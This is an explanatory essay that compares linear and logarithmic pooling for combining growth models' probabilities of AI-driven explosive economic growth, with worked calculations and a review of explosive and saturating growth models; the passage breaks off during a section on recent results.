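# Linear versus Logarithmic Pooling When One Growth Model Nearly Rules Out Explosive Growth

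## The forecasting problem and the two pooling rules

Economists project growth with models, sets of equations that relate output to workers, machines and technology. Some forecasters now use these models to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will push the growth of world output above 30% a year at some point before 2100. Suppose a forecaster has two models, and the probability is 30% under one and 0.1% under the other. The forecaster must give a single figure to someone who will act on it, and so needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one.

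The two standard pooling rules give very different results here. A linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 15.05%. A logarithmic pool averages the log odds, which are probabilities on a scale that stretches out the region near zero, and gives about 2.0%. Both figures come from the same two models, but a government would probably plan differently for a one-in-seven chance than for a one-in-fifty chance.

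### Explosive and saturating growth

Explosive growth here means growth of world output above 30% a year, a threshold taken from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles about every two years and eight months and is nearly fourteen times its original size after a decade. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Even China, the best-known recent case of rapid growth, averaged only 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by catching up with richer countries.

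Saturating growth means growth that stays near today's rate, slows or levels off. It roughly matches what Davidson calls the "standard story", forecasts ranging from a marked slowdown to a modest rise in growth, say to 4% a year.

Some outcomes fall between the two terms. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares published scenarios, includes one in which growth climbs steadily over twenty years to 18% a year. That is about six times today's rate, but it would still count as a "no" on the question of explosive growth. The probability of explosive growth covers only outcomes that cross a particular threshold, so a model that assigns it 0.1% could still assign a high probability to large changes in growth below that threshold.

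The models disagree mainly over whether AI can stand in for human workers. If it cannot, each extra machine adds less output because there are only so many people to run the machines, and growth settles down to the pace at which technology improves. If it can, output buys more AI workers, who produce more output and more research, in a self-reinforcing loop. The models also disagree about how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) state in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the feedback loops overcomes the diminishing returns to research. A modest change in an assumption can therefore move a model from steady to explosive growth, and two competent modellers can give probabilities of explosive growth that differ by a factor of hundreds.

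### How far apart real forecasts are

The 30% and the 0.1% are illustrative, but similar gaps do occur. Davidson looked at an expert survey on growth to 2100 in which every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Normal (bell-shaped) curves fit the experts' answers well and give explosive growth a probability far below 1%. Davidson's own estimate was above 10%, the product of a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does.

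Part of that gap comes from the shape chosen for the tail of the distribution. He points out that the experts' answers are strictly compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth, since nobody asked them about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. He thinks 9% is unlikely to be what they believed, but a near-zero probability can still depend heavily on the tail's shape.

More recent work finds the same spread. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Even in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts forecast growth of only around 4%.

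Some economists' forecasts fall well outside that range. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour exists. The first estimate covers only the near term and the second is conditional on a technology nobody has yet built, so averaging them as they stand would be a mistake. In the survey, differences over what highly capable AI would do to the economy account for more of the disagreement than differences over how soon such AI will arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved, and someone who needs a number would still have to combine the views.

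### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. A 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
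|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

Probabilities of 1% and 0.1% differ by only 0.9 percentage points, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, which is more than half the difference in log-odds between 1% and 30%.

Log odds are used because they measure evidence. Neyman's (2024) doctoral thesis in computer science, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times likelier to come up positive in people who have it. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, from 1 to 999 up to 10 to 999, so the patient's chance of having the disease rises to about 1%. For someone who began at 30%, the same result would raise the odds to 30 to 7, or 81%. The first person's probability rises by less than a percentage point and the second's by 51 points, but both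 rise by 2.3 in log odds, as they would from any starting point.

The explosive model's 30% implies odds about 428 times those implied by the saturating model's 0.1%. To move from the lower probability to the higher one, a forecaster would need evidence about 428 times as likely to appear in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that is not. That is far more evidence than a gap of 30 percentage points would suggest to most people.

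### The two formulas

Both rules need weights, the shares of influence that the forecaster gives to each source. Weights are never negative and sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew's 2024 survey *Opinion Pooling* illustrates them with three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the average is 50%. If the most optimistic epidemiologist does not work directly on polio, one might give her a weight of one fifth and the others two fifths each, which lowers the average to 46%.

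For two models with probabilities p and q, and weights w and 1 − w, the linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean:

```
linear pool = w·p + (1 − w)·q
```

Linear pooling works like choosing a model at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then using the probability that model gives.

The logarithmic pool starts from the weighted geometric mean, in which one multiplies the probabilities together after raising each to the power of its weight. With equal weights and two models, that is just the square root of the product. A complication arises here that the linear pool does not have. Take geometric means of the epidemiologists' probabilities for "eradicated" and, separately, for "not eradicated", and the results are 43.8% and 45.8%, which do not add up to 100%. The remedy is to divide each by their sum, which turns the 43.8% into 48.9%. For a yes/no event the whole recipe is:

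```
                        p^w · q^(1−w)
log pool = ───────────────────────────────────────
           p^w · q^(1−w) + (1−p)^w · (1−q)^(1−w)
```

This looks clumsy, but the clumsiness vanishes on the odds scale. The pooled probability of "no" has the same denominator, with (1−p)^w · (1−q)^(1−w) on top. Divide the pooled "yes" by the pooled "no" to get the pooled odds, and the denominators cancel:

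```
pooled odds = [p/(1−p)]^w · [q/(1−q)]^(1−w)
```

Now take logarithms of both sides. Powers turn into multipliers and the product turns into a sum:

```
pooled log odds = w · ln[p/(1−p)] + (1−w) · ln[q/(1−q)]
```

The rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities therefore gives the same forecast as the weighted average of the log odds, for any number of models. Neyman calls the log-odds version perhaps the most natural way to see the rule, and interprets the logarithmic pool as what a hypothetical expert would believe after seeing evidence of average strength, if all the sources began from the same prior probability and then saw different evidence. Whether evidence should be averaged is a separate and contested question.

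Definitions of the formula in the literature require probabilities above zero. If one source gives an event a probability of exactly zero, its log odds are minus infinity, and the average is also minus infinity whatever finite log odds the other sources have.

Growth forecasts often give probabilities for many outcomes (under 2%, 2% to 4%, and so on) instead of for a single yes-or-no question. Logarithmic pooling also works here. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to total 100%. In an example from Neyman, one weather forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain chances of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%.

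### The opening case worked through

With equal weights, the linear pool of 30% and 0.1% is half of 30.1%, or 15.05%. The explosive model contributes 15 percentage points and the saturating model 0.05.

For the logarithmic pool, the geometric mean of the two "yes" probabilities is the square root of 0.30 × 0.001, or 1.73%, and that of the two "no" probabilities is the square root of 0.70 × 0.999, or 83.62%. Dividing the first by their sum, 85.36%, gives a pooled probability of 2.03%. Averaging the two log-odds, −0.85 and −6.91, gives −3.88, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 48, or the same 2.03%.

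Each pool is midway between the two models on its own scale but much closer to one of them on the other pool's scale, so calling either result "the middle" assumes a choice of scale. The logarithmic pool is 2 percentage points from the saturating model and 28 from the explosive one. In log odds, the linear pool (−1.73) is 0.9 from the explosive model and 5.2 from the saturating one.

The gap is so wide only because one of the probabilities is so small. Neyman imagines a meteorologist who must advise a governor on evacuating Miami and has three equally trusted weather models, which put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. Here is how the two rules compare, with equal weights throughout:

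| Case | Probabilities | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio eradicated by 2030 (Elkin and Pettigrew) | 20%, 60%, 70% | 50% | 48.9% |
| Hurricane hits Miami (Neyman) | 10%, 25%, 70% | 35% | 30.7% |
| Explosive growth by 2100 | 30%, 0.1% | 15.05% | 2.03% |

The choice of pooling rule hardly matters for the polio question, but it might matter to a governor near a decision threshold for the hurricane. For explosive growth, linear pooling gives a probability more than seven times as high as logarithmic pooling does, a larger difference than many disputes about the growth models would produce.

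### Where the rules come from

Both rules belong to the literature on "opinion pooling" in statistics, philosophy and economics. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. Since the 1960s, researchers have mostly proposed properties that a good rule should have and then proved which rules have them. In 1964 Albert Madansky proposed one such property, external Bayesianity, which requires that pooling and then updating on shared evidence give the same result as updating and then pooling. A 1986 review by Christian Genest and James Zidek is still the classic survey. Logarithmic pooling is also called geometric pooling, including in much of the philosophical work.

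Most of this work concerns groups of people, such as a panel of climate experts, a jury, or a company's board. Extending it to growth models is normal, since Dietrich and List include pooling estimates from different statistical studies among the uses of these rules, and Neyman's meteorologist pools models. But a growth model has no private information, and it reflects doubt about its own assumptions only if its builder accounts for that doubt. A theorem about experts who have honestly reported everything they know may therefore not apply to growth models.

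Several kinds of evidence bear on which rule suits the two growth models. Further arithmetic can show how much a near-zero probability affects each pool as it shrinks or as the weights change. How the growth models work also matters, because 0.1% might reflect a finding about the economy or might only restate an assumption that AI never replaces workers. Theorems establish which properties each rule preserves, while scoring rules and decision analysis measure the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Resolved forecasting questions provide track records, though a question about next year's election is only loosely comparable to one about 2100. Some forecasters have already had to combine growth scenarios of this kind, and their choices are on record.

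## What calculation shows: how each rule treats a near-zero probability

The pooled probabilities of 15% (linear) and 2% (logarithmic) both came from combining 30% and 0.1%. The 0.1% is less reliable than the 30%, because a small change in a model's assumptions could change it to 1% or one in a million. A simple test is to hold the explosive model at 30%, keep the weights equal, and lower the saturating model's probability step by step.

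### Lowering one probability towards zero

| Saturating model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Linear ÷ logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5% | 6.2% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 15.05% | 2.0% | 7.4 |
| One in a million | 15.00005% | 0.065% | 229 |
| One in a billion | 15.00000005% | 0.0021% | about 7,200 |
| 0 | 15% | 0 | no limit |

The linear pool barely moves. It is a sum of two terms, and neither term can be negative:

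```
linear pool = w·p + (1 − w)·q  ≥  w·p
```

With w at one half and p at 30%, the pool cannot fall below 15%, however small the saturating model's probability q is. Its maximum is 65%, reached when q is 100%.

The logarithmic pool has no such floor, because log odds go to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero. Each time q shrinks by a factor of ten, its log odds drop by about 2.3, and the pooled log odds drop by (1 − w) times that. With equal weights, the pooled odds shrink by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. For very small q, the pooled probability is then close to 0.65 times the square root of q, which gives 0.065% when q is one in a million. Lowering q from one in a million to one in a billion cuts the pooled probability by a factor of about 32, though nobody has records covering enough centuries to tell those two values of q apart.

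If any member with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the "veto effect" and count its absence as a disadvantage of the linear pool. However, their members are parts of a neural network with goals of their own, while a growth model has no interests to protect.

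In practice, a tiny probability affects a logarithmic pool almost as much as a zero does. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) imagine an opponent who controls both the forecasts and the outcome. One forecaster gives an event probability e^(−T), where the opponent can make T as large as it likes, and another gives it one half. If the first forecaster has weight w, the logarithmic pool is about e^(−wT). The opponent then makes the event happen. Under the log score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), the pool's penalty is about wT, which has no upper limit, while the penalty for the forecaster who said one half is only 0.7. They conclude that no method of learning weights from past performance can guarantee good results against such an opponent. They then assume that every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events given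 a 10% chance happen 10% of the time.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for combining sensor readings, reports a similar trade-off. When a system tracks several targets at once, logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to missed detections and linear pooling to clutter, meaning false alarms. If one sensor misses an aircraft, the logarithmic pool can lose it, and if one registers an aircraft that isn't there, the linear pool can keep it. For explosive growth, the choice of rule depends largely on whether the models are more likely to give it too little probability or too much.

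The family of rules that Koliander and colleagues call Hölder pooling includes rules between the linear and logarithmic pools. Each rule raises the probabilities to a power α, averages them, raises the average to the power 1/α and rescales. Setting α to 1 gives the linear pool, and the logarithmic pool is the limit as α goes to 0. With α at one half, the pooled probability in the opening case is 9.1%, and lowering the saturating model's probability to zero reduces it only to 8.2%. Any α above zero sets some floor on the pooled probability, so a forecaster who dislikes the veto can avoid it without using the plain average.

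### How much weight a tiny probability needs

Forecasters usually guard against a doubtful source by giving it less weight. A forecaster who thinks the saturating model is probably wrong can give it a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. This works as most people would expect under the linear pool, but under the logarithmic pool the protection depends on how extreme the model's probability is.

| Weight on the saturating model | Linear pool (either model) | Logarithmic pool, model at 0.1% | Logarithmic pool, model at one in a million |
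|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5% | 24.0% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 27% | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 15% | 2.0% | 0.065% |

When the explosive model gives explosive growth a 30% probability and a second model with 10% of the weight gives it one in a million, the logarithmic pool gives about 10% and the linear pool gives 27%. The logarithmic pool is lower because it averages the models' log odds, which are −0.85 and −13.8. A tenth of the gap of 13 is 1.3, and subtracting 1.3 from the explosive model's log odds divides its odds by 3.7.

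A 7% weight on the one-in-a-million model lowers the logarithmic pool to 15%, while the linear pool needs a 50% weight to fall that far. Someone who chose 7% because it felt negligible would halve the logarithmic forecast without meaning to. The same weight on a model that gives 0.1% would lower the logarithmic pool only to about 22%, so a forecaster cannot judge a weight without considering the probability it applies to.

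### Extremeness in either direction

Logarithmic pooling has no built-in bias against explosive growth. Log odds are symmetric around 50%, so swapping "yes" and "no" in every forecast swaps them in the pool. If one model assigns explosive growth a probability of 99.9% and another assigns it 70%, the logarithmic pool gives 98.0%, the mirror image of the opening case, while the linear pool gives 84.95%.

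Suppose the original disagreement is reversed, so that the explosive model gives 99.9999% and the saturating model a moderate 30%. The linear pool is then 65%, while the logarithmic pool is 99.85%, barely affected by the saturating model's 30%. If one model gives 0.1% and the other 99.9%, they are equally extreme in opposite directions, and both rules give 50%.

The effect is tiny at moderate probabilities. For reports of 30% and 80%, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, get 55% from averaging and 57% from logarithmic pooling, which gives the higher figure because 80% is further from even odds than 30% is. If one model reports exactly 0 and another exactly 1, the logarithmic formula becomes zero divided by zero. Tammet and colleagues point out that software which returns 50% in that case is applying its own convention.

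The logarithmic pool ends up closer to whichever source is more extreme, and whether that is sensible depends on why the source is extreme. Neyman gives an example where it is sensible. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives the three beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under the second bed, also sees nothing, and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 49.98% and leaves about 25% on each of the beds already checked. Neyman and Roughgarden make the same point with a yes/no event. If a calibrated expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the 0.1% must rest on strong evidence and the 50% gives no evidence either way, so a pool of 3% makes more sense than one of 25%.

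The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for linear pooling instead. It concedes that averaging seems to ignore extreme numbers, since 10% averaged with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does 10% averaged with one in a trillion. But a very small probability need not reflect much evidence. For example, one expert might give every possible sequence of the next twenty coin flips the same chance, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert seems to know something, although the first gives that sequence the more extreme probability. The logarithmic pool for that sequence is about one in 3,000, and the linear pool is 5%.

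Two cases from the discussion under the essay use the same ten estimates but call for opposite answers, so no formula that takes only those estimates as input can get both right. A critic of averaging imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and one says one in ten. The average is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet. The logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million, much nearer the truth. In reply, another reader imagined ten people estimating the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. Here the average is too low, and the logarithmic pool is far too low.

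### Pooling whole growth distributions

Forecasters often have a full probability curve over possible growth rates as well as a probability for one threshold. Suppose the saturating model gives a normal curve centred on growth of 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the explosive model gives one centred on 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. This explosive model puts the chance of growth above 30% at 69%, which is higher than in the opening case.

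The linear pool averages the two curves with equal weight. The result has two humps, a tall, narrow one at 2% growth a year and a low, broad one at 35%. Its average is 18.5% a year, which is misleading because only 3% of the probability lies between 10% and 20%. The chance of growth above 30% is 34.6%, half of the explosive model's 69%.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the curves together instead, and Koliander and colleagues give the formulas for the normal case. The product of two normal curves, each raised to its weight, is another normal curve with a single hump. What counts is each curve's precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread:

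```
pooled precision = 0.5 × (1/1²) + 0.5 × (1/10²)              = 0.505
pooled spread    = 1 / √0.505                                = 1.41
pooled centre    = (0.5 × 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 35) / 0.505   = 2.33
```

The saturating curve is ten times narrower than the explosive one, so it has a hundred times the precision. With equal weights, the centre of the logarithmic pool moves only 1/101 of the way from 2% to 35%. Growth above 30% is then nearly 20 standard deviations above the centre, with a probability of around 10^−86. Raising the explosive model's weight to 90% moves the centre to 4.7% and the standard deviation to 3.0 points, but the chance of explosive growth is still far below one in a trillion, compared with 62% under the linear pool. The logarithmic pool mostly follows the narrower model, and a growth model can be narrow just because its builder left out sources of doubt.

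If both curves had a spread of 5 points, the logarithmic pool would centre on 18.5%, more than three times that spread from the centre of either model. A forecaster who adopted it would put the most probability on growth rates that are very unlikely under both models.

One hump is sometimes the right answer. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with no view about a coin's bias and each watch 100 different flips. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. Averaging their curves gives two humps, near 70% and near 30%. Someone who had seen all 200 flips would have one hump, at 50%. The geometric pool also has one hump at 50%, but it is too wide, as if it reflected only 100 flips. One hump is right here because the coin has a single bias and each person saw a fair sample of flips. The growth models look more like rival accounts of how the economy works, of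 which at most one is right. Tammet and colleagues derive the weighted average as the correct rule when only one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which.

The 10^−86 also depends on the thin tails of the normal curve. We can replace the saturating model's curve with a Student's t curve with two degrees of freedom, which has the same centre of 2 and scale of 1 but tails that shrink much more slowly. The two curves are similar near the middle. Half the probability lies within 0.8 points of the centre for the t curve, and within 0.7 for the normal curve. But the chance of growth above 30% rises from about 10^−172 to 0.06%. The linear pool still gives explosive growth a probability of 34.6%, while logarithmic pooling of the two whole curves now gives it about 20%.

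If the probability of exceeding a growth rate falls off as a power of that rate in both models, the linear pool's tail eventually falls off as slowly as the heavier of the two, while the logarithmic pool's tail falls off at the weighted average of the two powers. If one model has a normal tail, the logarithmic pool's tail also shrinks like a normal tail, however heavy the other model's is. One model with a thin tail is therefore enough to nearly rule out extreme growth under the logarithmic rule, even though few people who draw a curve around 2% growth have thought hard about its shape at 30%.

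### How the list of outcomes changes the answer

For the same heavy-tailed pair, a forecaster who considered only whether growth exceeds 30% would pool 69% with 0.06% and get 3.6%. Pooling the whole curves gave about 20%. The models and weights are the same in both cases, but the results differ because the forecaster pools over a different partition, or list of mutually exclusive outcomes.

A smaller example with three growth outcomes shows how this happens. Each model assigns the top outcome the same probability as it did in the opening case.

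| Growth of world output | Explosive model | Saturating model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 40% | 98% | 69% | 87.1% |
| 5% to 30% | 30% | 1.9% | 15.95% | 10.5% |
| Over 30% | 30% | 0.1% | 15.05% | 2.4% |

The linear pool still gives 15.05% for the top outcome, because it uses only the probabilities that the models assign to that outcome. The logarithmic pool gives 2.4%, compared with 2.0% for the yes/no question. The geometric mean for "over 30%" is 1.73% in both calculations, but the rescaling differs. With two outcomes, the geometric mean for "not over 30%" is 83.6%. With three, the geometric means for the two lower outcomes are 62.6% and 7.5%, which add up to only 70.2%, so 1.73% is a larger share of the total.

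Splitting the outcomes other than explosive growth into finer categories can only raise the logarithmic pool's probability of explosive growth or leave it unchanged. It stays the same only if the models divide their remaining probability in the same proportions. The increase is larger when the models disagree more about ordinary growth. Suppose there are three outcomes, the last of which is explosive growth. The explosive model gives them 0.1%, 69.9% and 30%, and the saturating model gives them 99.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The models still assign explosive growth 30% and 0.1%, but the logarithmic pool now gives it 23%, which is more than the linear pool does. Splitting explosive growth itself has the opposite effect. If the explosive model divides its 30% evenly between "30% to 50%" and "over 50%", and the saturating model divides its 0.1% nine to one, the logarithmic pool of the opening case falls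 from 2.0% to 1.8%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* first objects that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. A reader proposed rescaling each probability to a third. The essay's author answered that a probability should not rise predictably just because somebody asked about two more events.

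The linear pool avoids the problem because merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result. This property is called marginalization, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that the logarithmic pool lacks it. For the logarithmic pool, using the whole curve is at least less arbitrary than choosing a particular set of thresholds. Since the weights sum to one, logarithmic pooling of curves gives the same answer whether the forecaster draws them over growth rates or over doubling times. But that answer depends on the exact shape of the tails, which model builders know least about.

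It can also be a drawback that a rule's result doesn't depend on how the outcomes are listed. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants two professors' opinions about Richard Nixon and also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, intending to disregard any professor who gives that a positive probability. Merging the outcomes before pooling loses that warning. Likewise, if a growth model put 5% on growth above 1,000% a year, that would be a reason to distrust the probability it gives for 30% growth.

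The linear pool gives inconsistent results when an outcome is ruled out, because the answer depends on whether the outcome is dropped before or after averaging. Suppose we learn that growth has passed 5%, which rules out the lowest outcome in the table. Dropping that outcome from the linear pool leaves 15.95% and 15.05%, so the chance of explosive growth becomes 48.5%. Dropping it from each model first puts that chance at 50% in the explosive model and 5% in the saturating model, for an average of 27.5%. The logarithmic pool gives 18.7% in either order. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes it as a key property of the logarithmic family that eliminating some outcomes leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. The linear figures disagree because the saturating model gave growth above 5% only a 2% chance. The news should therefore have removed nearly all of that model's influence,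 but averaging again at equal weights restores its share to one half.

### Yearly chances and century-long chances

The same thing happens, less obviously, when forecasters choose a time span. A model might give the chance of explosive growth in each year or by 2100. If, for simplicity, each model has the same chance every year and the 75 years from 2026 to 2100 are independent, a 30% chance by 2100 is 0.47% a year, and a 0.1% chance by 2100 is about one in 75,000 a year. The forecaster can pool the two chances by 2100, or pool the yearly chances and then calculate the chance by 2100. The table shows the results of both methods, with equal weights and the saturating model's chance by 2100 fixed at 0.1%.

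| Explosive model's chance by 2100 | Linear, pooled once | Linear, pooled yearly | Logarithmic, pooled once | Logarithmic, pooled yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.05% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 45.05% | 68.1% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

At 30% the order hardly matters. At 90% it changes the linear answer by 23 points and nearly halves the logarithmic one.

Under the linear rule, pooling once for the whole century gives a different answer from pooling each year because only the first method lets the models' weights change with the evidence. Pooling once assumes that one of the models is right for the whole century, so each year without explosive growth is evidence against the explosive model. In the 90% case, that model's weight would fall from one half to about 9% by the last year, and the pooled chance for that year would fall with it. Pooling yearly keeps the weight at one half through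 2100, as if a coin flip chose a new model each January. That assumption doesn't suit two rival theories of growth, so it is better to convert each model's yearly chances into a century-long chance before averaging.

Under the logarithmic rule, the discrepancy again comes from partition dependence. Koliander and colleagues show that this rule preserves independence between the parts of a forecast when every source assumes it, so pooling year by year gives the same result as pooling over every possible history of the 75 years. The question "by 2100 or not?" merges all the histories that contain explosive growth into one outcome, and merging them before pooling raises their pooled share from 4.7% to 8.7%. Neither order is better justified here, and a forecaster who uses the logarithmic pool has to choose a time span and a list of growth rates before the rule gives an answer.

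## Where a growth model's near-zero probability comes from

The result of a logarithmic pool depends heavily on whether a saturating model gives explosive growth a probability of 0.1% or one in a million, so anyone who uses that rule needs to know how the modeller arrived at the figure. In most growth models, people invest some of each year's output in more capital, such as machines and buildings. Explosive and saturating models differ mainly in whether the other inputs, workers and technology, also grow when output grows.

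### Why some models explode

Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in every standard model, but it cannot sustain growth alone, since extra machines need people to run them.

The result changes if workers can be accumulated too. Doubling both workers and capital doubles output, since one could build a second copy of every factory and staff it. This doesn't require better technology, because any number of factories can use the same designs. If the larger economy also improves its technology, output more than doubles. These increasing returns make growth speed up, because the extra output allows a still larger increase in inputs.

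Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe such growth with an equation in which output Y increases in proportion to a power of itself:

```
dY/dt = k · Y^c        growth rate = k · Y^(c−1)
```

If c is exactly 1, the economy grows at a constant rate, and if c is below 1, growth slows as the economy gets bigger. If c is above 1, growth accelerates. Solving the equation shows that growth takes about 30/(c − 1) years to rise from 3% to 30%, which is 150 years if c is 1.2 and 75 years if c is 1.4. A modeller who sets c at 1.3 therefore gets no explosive growth this century, and one who sets it at 1.5 gets it in the 2080s. If neither allows for uncertainty about c, their probabilities of explosive growth by 2100 are 0 and 1.

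Davidson argues that workers were accumulable until about 1880, meaning that more output led to more workers. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then birth rates fell as incomes rose, and extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do any human job would restore this feedback loop, because people could spend output on more AI workers.

The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that 10% more research effort eventually raises the level of US technology by only about 3%, a ratio of 0.32. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth explodes if this ratio plus the returns to capital exceeds 1, so the returns to capital must exceed 0.68. The returns to capital are the percentage by which output rises when capital, including AI workers, rises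 by 1% and technology stays the same. The argument about copying factories suggests that they are close to 1, well above 0.68.

Erdil and Besiroglu have a second argument, which works even with no technological progress and no increasing returns. If AI workers are cheap enough, investment alone can expand the workforce very quickly. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computer hardware and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, growth passes 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which is similar to past saving rates in Western countries. The argument is sensitive to the brain estimate. If matching a person took ten times as much computation, their formula would require the economy to save all of its output.

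### Why others do not

Davidson reviewed models that economists use to project world output to 2100. Most of them take the number of workers from United Nations population projections and assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Capital is the only input that can accumulate, so growth in output per person settles at the rate of technological improvement. The modeller chooses that rate in advance, usually to match an average from the period since 1900. The resulting projections are mostly for growth of between 1% and 3% a year per person.

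Other models treat technology as the product of researchers' work. If ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires ever more researchers. Their number grew fast enough in the twentieth century, but the UN expects population growth to slow, and in these models growth per person slows with it. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that such a model explains the steady growth of the recent past. But the same models give explosive growth if one assumes that AI can replace workers, so the same equations can produce either a saturating forecast or an explosive one.

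Some models also let AI take over most work and still limit growth, because they include a few essential tasks that only people can do. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to put them together, production can go no faster than that person. Benjamin Jones gives a real case in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But farming has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent, so even very rapid progress there barely affects total growth.

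This kind of bottleneck limits long-run growth, but the forecast is about whether growth passes 30% at any point before 2100. Davidson points out that the automated part of the economy could grow very fast for a while before the remaining human tasks came to dominate spending. A model could therefore predict the long-run growth rate correctly and still miss an earlier decade of explosive growth.

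### Models fitted to ten thousand years of growth

Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model with accelerating growth to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Davidson used this model to calculate when growth would first pass 30%, then built a variant, the growth multiplier model, to correct two of its weaknesses.

| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
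|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | never reached |

Roodman's model also gives a median of about 7% for growth in 2020, roughly twice the average of the preceding two decades. It treats the slow growth of recent decades as bad luck that will not continue. Apart from allowing for measurement error, it weights ancient data as heavily as recent data.

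The growth multiplier model starts from the current growth rate instead. Davidson divides history into periods in which output grew by 60% and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. The model draws future changes at random from that list, giving recent ones more weight. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time world output doubled. If it started at 3% and kept rising at that pace, it would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 75 years. In 15% of cases, the model never reaches explosive growth.

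These forecasts also depend on the choice of data and assumptions. With data from 1300 onwards, Roodman's model still gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability above one half, but with data from 1600 onwards it does not. Both models assume in effect that more output still leads to more workers. Davidson trusts them only if AI makes that true again, which is one reason his overall probability of about 30% is lower than either model's.

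### Results from 2025 and 2026

The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised September 2025) concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not, because research could run into its own limits.

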